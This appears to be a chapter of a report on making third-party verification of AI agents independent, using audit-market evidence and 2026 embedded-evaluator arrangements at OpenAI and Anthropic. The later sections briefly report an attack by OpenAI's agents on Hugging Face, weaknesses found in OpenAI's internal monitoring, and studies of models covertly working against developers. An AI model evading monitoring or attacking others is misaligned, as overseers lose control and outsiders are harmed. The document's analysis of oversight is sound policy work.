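A bank that can't test all of a vendor's claims itself may want a verifier to do it. Vendors often offer to pick a firm, pay it and send the bank the report. Most audit markets work this way, and it gives the verifier a reason to please the company it is judging. Researchers have measured how much this affects what verifiers report, though mostly outside the AI industry.

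### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, usually by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Even so, auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably never took all the samples.

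Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The new rules lasted two years:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, well above the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
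- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors didn't expect it. For particles in boiler smoke, the two sets of readings at those plants were very different:

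| Who took the reading | Above the legal limit | Between 75% and 100% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors chosen by the plants | 7% | 73% |
| Colleges repeating the readings | 59% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

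The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit, and those were the plants that reduced their pollution. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

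According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. Software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes probably also depend on each other. With central payment alone, plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and with a higher fee alone, auditors could keep the extra money.

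### Carrying the result over to AI

The Gujarat auditors measured physical quantities, so a college could return to the same chimney with the same equipment, and a very different reading would cast doubt on the auditor's. Some checks on AI agents can be repeated in the same way. If a verifier reports that the loan agent's log recorded all 59 test actions, a second team can repeat those actions on the same version of the agent. But if the verifier concludes that the agent treats applicants fairly, a second team could honestly disagree, and a bonus for matching the second team might reward conventional opinions.

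Random assignment also needs enough qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the main organisations assessing the safety of the most advanced AI have only a few hundred people doing that work, many of them specialists in one kind of risk. If only three firms were suitable, a vendor could still try to stay on good terms with all of them. Each firm would also need time to learn a complicated system, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in such settings.

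The effect on the plants depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants. If nothing happens to a vendor whose agent fails an audit, honest auditing may improve the report without improving the agent. A bank can put some pressure on the vendor itself by making its payment depend on the audit result.

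The experiment also ran for only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. It is still better evidence than anything comparable in AI, and it gives buyers a warning sign. If a verifier's past reports show most agents scoring just above the pass mark, the verifier may be adjusting its results. Vendors may also have tuned their agents to pass narrowly, so the bank would need to repeat some of the tests to find out which happened.

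### Bond raters and factory inspectors

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, and in July 1974 it began charging the companies it rated. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, and the difference disappeared afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

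Higher ratings may be no less accurate, because a company that pays an agency may also give it more private information. After the switch, ratings paid for by issuers became relatively better predictors of default than ratings paid for by investors. A vendor could similarly argue that it would show more to a verifier it hired than to one it didn't. This is a good reason to require access in the contract, which can be done without letting the vendor choose the verifier.

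Charging the reader of the report creates other conflicts. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that raters paid by investors tend to favour what those investors want, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduces the bias. A bank wants an accurate report when it is choosing between agents, but it may prefer a reassuring report once it has used an agent for a year and declined thousands of people.

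*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analyzed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories that supply international brands. Inspectors from one large private auditing company carried out the audits in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between factories, but the payer was not assigned at random, so other differences between the audits may explain part of the gap.

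That effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. The studies measure different things, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the plants in Gujarat also had more control over their audits. They chose the auditor, paid it and could replace it. In the supply-chain data, the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory could pay for an audit it didn't control. This fits the idea that the power to choose and dismiss a verifier matters more than who pays, though neither study tested that directly.

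Besides money, the makeup of the team influenced what inspectors recorded. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, and teams with more training recorded more violations. A bank should therefore ask which firm employs the verifiers, which people will do the work, and whether those people have worked for this vendor before.

### How likely exposure has to be

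Suppose a favourable report on the loan agent would raise the expected value of the verifier's future business with the vendor by $100,000. If the report is false and someone exposes it, the verifier loses $1 million in fines, damages and lost clients. Let G be the gain, L the loss and p the chance of exposure. A false report then gains G and costs pL on average, so honesty pays only if:

pL > G, or p > G / L

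Here that means p must be above 10%. Many verifiers would report honestly anyway, but a bank usually can't tell which ones.

| Gain from a favourable report | Loss if exposed | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000,000 | 10% |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | No chance is high enough |
| $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 1% |

Random assignment roughly achieves the situation in the last row. A verifier that can't win repeat business by pleasing the vendor gains little from a false report, so even a small risk of exposure may deter it from filing one. The vendor could still offer a bribe, which is one reason to keep checking the verifier's reports.

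The chance of exposure depends on how someone checks. If a second team repeats the work behind one report in five, and detects a false report half the time, the chance of exposure is exactly 10%, which is barely enough. Suppose instead that it repeats a random fifth of the findings in every report. If a false report rests on three false findings, and each repeat test has an even chance of catching a false one, the chance of exposure is:

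1 − 0.9³ = 27%

Checking a little of every report therefore deters more than checking a few reports thoroughly, at least in this example. It may also cost more, because the second team has to set up for every agent.

The calculation is less reassuring for a verifier with many clients. One that shades its reports for 20 vendors gains $2 million. If its owners can lose at most the $1 million the firm is worth, even certain exposure won't deter them, as long as they collect the money first. Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof. Small, new firms are most prone to this problem, and many companies that assess AI are both. A bank can reduce the risk by asking whether the verifier carries professional liability insurance and how many clients it has ever failed.

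### The arrangements on offer for AI

Fortune (2026) objects that the organisations building the most advanced models also decide what counts as passing a safety test, which aircraft makers and drug companies can't do. Several arrangements could give at least part of that decision to someone else.

A vendor can already buy a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other matters such as privacy. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for agents. An independent verification organisation (IVO) would be a private body that a government licenses to check whether AI developers meet set safety outcomes. Governments could also test systems themselves, require developers to buy insurance, or set up a body,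 often called an auditor of auditors, to inspect the verifiers.

| Arrangement | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | A clean report based on evidence that nobody checked |
| AIUC-1 | Vendor, from auditors the scheme accepts | Vendor | Vendor | A valid certificate for an agent whose main fault was outside the tests |
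| Licensed IVO | Developer, from a government list | Developer | Developer can switch; government can revoke the licence | IVOs win clients by being lenient |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer, though the developer can change insurers | Cheap cover and few checks until a very large claim |
| Government evaluator | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Government | Budget cuts, political pressure or too little access |
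| Auditor of auditors | Government or a public body | Probably a levy | Government | Inspectors approve the paperwork and miss false reports |

In the first three rows, the company under examination picks the verifier, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment.

### Certificates that the vendor buys

A SOC 2 report can help a bank check ordinary security, such as who can access its customers' data. Only the security part is compulsory, so a vendor can have a clean report that doesn't cover whether its agent declines the right people. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes conventional security audits as mature and assessment of AI-specific risks as much less developed. AIUC-1 is closer to what the bank needs because it is about agents. Its link to insurance could make the scheme more rigorous if the insurers who pay for losses have a say in the standard. But AIUC benefits when vendors seek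 certificates and buy insurance, so the bank should still read the test results behind a certificate.

Allegations against Delve, a start-up selling compliance software, show what could go wrong if the same company helps a vendor prepare its evidence and finds it an auditor. *Delve*, by an anonymous writer called deepdelver, alleges that the company gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place, and that auditors signed near-identical reports without independent work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the accusations, which concern SOC 2 and the security standard ISO 27001, as unproven. Delve denies them, saying that its software organises information for auditors, that independent licensed auditors issue the reports, and that the supposedly fabricated evidence consists of templates for customers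 to adapt.

If the allegations are true, a buyer could have received a report with an outside auditor's name on it and couldn't have told from that page that anything was wrong. IANS warns that companies that relied on the certificates may then be legally exposed. In the loan agent's case, those companies could include the bank.

Whatever the truth about Delve, the bank can make some simple checks. It can ask who introduced the vendor to its auditor and whether the introducer earns a fee. It can ask the auditor directly which evidence the auditor collected itself. A bank with many suppliers can also compare their audit reports, because two companies with different systems should not have the same test descriptions, sample sizes and exceptions.

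### The case for licensed verifiers

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the IVO idea and then objects to it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety outcomes and license private regulators, and AI developers must buy oversight from one of those regulators. The AI policy writer Dean Ball supports a version called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

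Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than the companies building it, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. A law could instead set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and let IVOs work out how to test for it. IVOs would compete to find better methods, and the government could revoke the licences of bad ones. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* accepts that only a government can set minimum standards that apply to everyone. But Fathom describes IVO certification as voluntary, so the least careful developers could opt out.

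The Institute objects that developers would typically choose and pay their IVO. If one of two licensed IVOs is known to be stricter, a developer has good reason to hire the other. Competition would then reward leniency instead of better methods. The evidence from Gujarat supports the objection. The auditors there were also private firms with licences that the regulator could revoke, but licensing alone did not keep them honest.

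Giving a certificate legal force makes the problem worse. If certification protects a developer from a lawsuit that might cost it $5 million, a lenient verifier is worth far more to it, which increases the gain in the deterrence calculation. The people harmed would also be less able to sue, and lawsuits are another way false reports come to light.

A government could address these problems without abandoning IVOs. It could keep licensing them but assign them to developers at random, pay them from a levy and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Developers would no longer choose their IVO, so IVOs would stop competing for customers. The government could replace that competition by assigning more work to the IVOs whose findings hold up best.

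American legislators are considering several versions:

| Measure | Who would check developers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Licensed IVOs that the largest developers must hire, in the version introduced in July | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Discussion draft |
| SB 813 (California) | Private bodies accredited by the attorney general, with protection from lawsuits for developers that meet their standards | Failed in the 2026 session |
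| Connecticut pilot | Up to five IVOs approved by the state, whose certificates help a company in court without fully protecting it | Enacted in spring 2026 |

The Institute describes the bills and the Connecticut law, and adds that Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), which covers the federal proposals as of 4 December, reports that the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. A verifier could therefore have little to check a developer against except the developer's own commitments.

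Supporters and drafters also seem to have different checks in mind. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom author, supports the FRONTIER Act's predecessor and promises independent crash tests of the products. According to the Institute, the IVOs in the July bill would audit how developers manage risk. A developer with an excellent process for managing risk could still sell a bad product.

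The federal proposals target the most advanced AI, so they would probably not cover a small vendor selling a loan agent, even if the vendor uses a covered company's model.

### Whether insurers would do better

The Institute for Law & AI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. It argues that insurers reduce risk because they want to offer cheaper cover and limit their claims, as car insurers do when they offer safety training and devices that monitor driving. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a developer's risk, so it has a reason to hire a rigorous verifier, whereas a vendor might gain from a lenient one.

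Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else pays for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that the outcome depends on whether this effect is stronger than the insurer's efforts to prevent losses. Insurers can inspect customers, charge riskier ones more, make them bear part of each loss and refuse cover. But in some markets they have underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information that could be used in court. Trout works at AIUC, which sells AI insurance, although other organisations funded the research.

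Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for rare disasters that harm outsiders, where customers put little pressure on the company. He expects it to help less with small risks and faulty products, because buyers already punish those. The declined applicant fits neither case well. Her loss is small and routine, but she didn't buy the agent, so she can't take her custom elsewhere. If the agent wrongly declines a thousand people and ten of them sue, the insurer receives only ten claims. The insurer also pays for the vendor's defence, so in her case it may prefer a log that reveals little.

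Another problem arises when a loss could far exceed the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $10 million and a disaster would cost $1 billion. A check that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to the insurer and $10 million in total to everyone who would bear the loss. The insurer will therefore refuse to pay for many checks that are worth much more than they cost. Raising the limit would help if an insurer were willing to sell that much cover.

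Many insurers are reluctant to cover AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. According to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, Google has arranged AI cover through Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but such deals remain exceptions.

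The most serious objection is that insurers don't know which models a customer runs, how it governs them or whether the controls it claims to have exist, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. Insurance Business also quotes the view that compulsory audits would help insurers write clearer policies. If so, insurance can't replace verifiers and can only change who hires them, because insurers need them too.

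Trout's proposal tries to deal with competition between insurers. It would require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer, and would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Developers in a mutual pay for each other's disasters, so they have a reason to watch each other. But they would also own the body that inspects them, and they would share an interest in low standards wherever the harm falls on people who can't claim.

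Trout (2024) suggested that the government should insure developers and charge them according to their risk. That would remove the insurer's incentive to underprice, but officials would have to estimate the risk, so someone would still have to examine the systems. It also wouldn't help with a disaster too large for any government to pay for.

Compulsory insurance seems better than letting a developer choose its own IVO when losses are large and provable and the victims can claim. It has little advantage for small harms that people rarely discover. Governments could also combine compulsory insurance with verification by having the insurer choose the IVO.

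### Government evaluators and an auditor of auditors

Government evaluators don't depend on a developer for income, but they may still depend on it for access, because companies have mostly allowed testing voluntarily. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work inside companies, which could reduce that dependence. Governments also have conflicts of interest, such as wanting AI companies to invest in their country, and a minister can quietly cut an evaluator's budget. Money and staff are limited too. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, one of the largest such bodies, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The institute is unlikely to spend any of that on checking a bank's loan agent, so the banking supervisor is a more realistic public check.

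*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors do most of the auditing and that another body oversee them. The model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron. The board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards.

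In the deterrence calculation, such a body makes exposure more likely and its consequences worse, but it doesn't change the gain from pleasing a client. American companies still hire their own financial auditors. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former heads of the SEC supported making companies change auditors regularly, but that reform didn't pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* itself concludes that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

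Its appendix on payment lists alternatives to having the audited company pay: insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. According to the appendix, auditors would probably have better incentives if insurers or regulators paid them, but it recommends no particular model because there is so little evidence. That caution is reasonable, although it postpones a decision that could affect the rest of the scheme. Several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have a stake in how the market develops.

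### Appointing a verifier for the loan agent

The bank doesn't have to wait for legislation. It can copy much of the Gujarat scheme in its contract with the vendor:

- The two sides agree on five acceptable firms, and someone outside both companies draws one at random.
- They fix the fee in advance at a level that covers the work, and pay it into an account that neither can touch.
- Neither side can dismiss the firm because of its findings.
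- A second firm repeats a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the agent, and part of the fee depends on how well the results match.

The repeat tests should cover facts that two competent teams ought to agree on, such as whether the agent sent a decline after a failed income check. For matters of judgment, the bank could ask both firms for written reasons without making any payment depend on whether they agree.

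A small bank may not be able to afford an audit alone. If ten banks use the same agent and split the cost of a €100,000 audit, each would pay €10,000. The vendor would also deal with one thorough audit instead of ten shallow ones, which is a good argument for the banks to use when they negotiate with it. Each bank would still need to check its own settings, because an agent that works well at one bank may decline the wrong people at another with a different income threshold.

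The applicant is not a party to this contract. Both companies may want the verifier to conclude that the agent works, and a random draw from a list they wrote together won't select a firm that both consider too strict. The banking supervisor could fix that by writing the list or adding firms to it.

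## Setting the verifier's access and right to publish

Even if a random draw picks the loan agent's verifier and the vendor has no control over the fee, the verifier needs an account on the vendor's platform, the raw logs and time with the engineers. If the vendor can end that access whenever it likes, it still has leverage over the verifier.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published post. METR has more freedom when a developer publishes a model's weights, the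 numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download and run the model. It lists its evaluations of several DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement.

Future access counts as a gain in the deterrence calculation for verifiers, just as future fees do. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. After METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, though they stood by their findings. Even an honest, unpaid evaluator may soften its wording if it hopes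 to be invited back.

### Four levels of assurance

The value of a verifier's report also depends on how much the verifier saw. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What readers must take on trust | Position in January 2026 |
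|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with much of the information supplied by the company | Many of the company's statements, and most of what happens outside that system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions still, but deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
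| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out deception that would matter | Nothing that would change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

A higher level means that the auditor took less on trust, not that the system is safer. A dangerous agent could receive an accurate and very critical AAL-2 report.

At AAL-1, the verifier might submit 300 fictitious applications to the loan agent and read test reports that the vendor selected. At AAL-2, the verifier might also read raw logs and records of release decisions, interview engineers, and examine how the vendor handles faults in general. Neither audit would rule out that the vendor gave the verifier a more carefully configured copy of the agent than its customers get. An AAL-4 audit would have to rule that out, which is difficult because the vendor controls the computers that produce the evidence. The paper calls for research and early trials to make the top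 two levels feasible.

Most outside evaluators have much less access than that. They can usually only send a model requests and read its replies, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) notes, and can't examine its weights or internal activity. Developers that allow more usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the public rarely sees the terms.

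The paper also suggests ways to protect secrets during a deeper audit. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Alternatively, an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share, although the auditor would then also have to trust the summary.

### The first embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month, pledging among other things to work with an outside auditor or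 evaluator. The accord didn't specify how those reviews should work, so the companies and evaluators had to negotiate the terms themselves.

The table compares the main arrangements of 2026. The terms of the summer pilot come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and Accenture's terms come mostly from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). thezvi quotes at length from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements of the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November.

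| Evaluator | Who selected it | Who funds it | Scope | Staff interviews | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Agreed with OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | OpenAI's internal monitoring system | Some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions | A broad summary; OpenAI got the full 61 pages |
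| Accenture at Anthropic, announced 18 September | Anthropic | Anthropic | Attempts to make models misbehave, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Direct contact with employees | Unsettled when announced | Unsettled when announced |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Staff OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports |
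| METR at OpenAI, November | OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Confidential material | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Confidential material | Findings, but nothing on models used only internally |
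| Goodfire at OpenAI, November | OpenAI | Unclear | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear | Confidential material | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The researchers were accompanied on site by OpenAI staff and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They saw internal code and documentation and found weaknesses in the monitoring. Because they couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions, readers of the public summary couldn't tell how much was missing. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

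The November agreements are more open about redactions, but each covers a narrow subject. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors see more internal material than in an ordinary outside test, but their scopes look too narrow for AAL-2, which requires a view of the whole company.

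The assessors also have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams.

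Goodfire's role is the hardest to call verification. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. thezvi thinks its work resembles a contractor's. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer choosing an AI agent shouldn't count it as an independent check.

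Like a model's system card, this work provides no evidence about a loan agent that another vendor builds on an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

### Publishing what staff say

Apollo has agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

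Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it or the monitoring records show the same gap. Otherwise, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused an attestation and that the refusal weakens Apollo's conclusion about monitoring.

The rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken, an assessor may misunderstand, and a formal statement commits the company to a version of events that later evidence could disprove. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if the only evidence for it is what someone said.

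The right to report a refusal reduces that problem because readers at least learn that something is missing. Suppose staff tell assessors something worth publishing in half of all assessments, and a fifth of those disclosures reveal a serious problem. The assessors can never prove the matter independently. OpenAI declines to attest to 90% of the serious problems and, for reasons of confidentiality, to 30% of the harmless matters. If a report mentions a refusal, the chance that a serious problem lies behind it is:

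(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

If assessors couldn't mention refusals, readers would see the same blank whether OpenAI had declined or the staff had said nothing of interest. The chance that the blank hides a serious problem would be:

(0.5 × 0.18) / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) = 13%

The percentages are invented, but the difference comes from the uncertainty Dye described about whether there was anything to disclose. The right also gives OpenAI a reason to attest to harmless matters, since an unexplained refusal looks bad. If it did so, the remaining refusals would be more revealing.

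The rule may still discourage staff from talking. Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants attested, and if only three approved employees knew about the monitor, OpenAI could probably guess who mentioned it. If an employee without approval contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is unlikely to reassure a worried employee.

### Trade secrets and commercial ties

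The companies have secrets worth protecting. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also lets it withhold material because of security risks or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. Security is a fair reason for some redactions, because a detailed description of an unrepaired fault could help an attacker.

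Some trade secrets are also safety evidence. How OpenAI rewards a model during training is commercially sensitive, but Apollo needs to know it to judge whether training encouraged the model to work against its developers. If the company alone decides what counts as a secret, it can remove the evidence for an unwelcome finding without objecting to the finding. OpenAI has promised not to redact material merely because it is unfavourable, but an outsider can't check whether it keeps that promise.

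Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions on publication have also been unclear. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. According to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Those firms probably have the least power to refuse. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, but the summer pilot did not meet that standard.

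Some critics care more about the evaluators' other business. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, and the number of signatories later passed 200. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the conditions were that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. The letter also called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

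Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture the same day. The two companies already had a large commercial partnership, with an announced joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture also launched a security product built on Claude in March 2026 and expected its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in the coming year. Accenture therefore seems to fail the letter's condition on other business. A harsh report on Claude could hurt sales of Accenture's own services, even if Anthropic never complained.

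Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying that the work is urgent and there is no settled system for funding it. It says that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources and that other evaluators will follow. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which a nonprofit would struggle to match. Accenture may do useful technical work, but its reports would be more convincing if an evaluator without those business ties repeated some of the tests.

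Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have also questioned METR's independence, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. A bank should ask any verifier about personal and investor ties as well as fees.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni the week before. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that it doesn't fire people for raising safety concerns.

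The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers also wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

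OpenAI has not published details of the alleged breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The effect on other employees may be similar either way. An engineer who knows about a fault has seen a colleague lose his job over what the colleague says were conversations with an evaluator. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the person whose job was to talk to METR says nobody told him which conversation broke them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

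Part of the problem for an evaluator is missing evidence. It can report that OpenAI refused to attest to something an employee said, but it has nothing to report if the employee was too frightened to talk to it. A bank faces the same problem on a smaller scale if the loan agent's vendor has ten engineers who all know which of them spoke to the verifier.

### Minimum terms to demand

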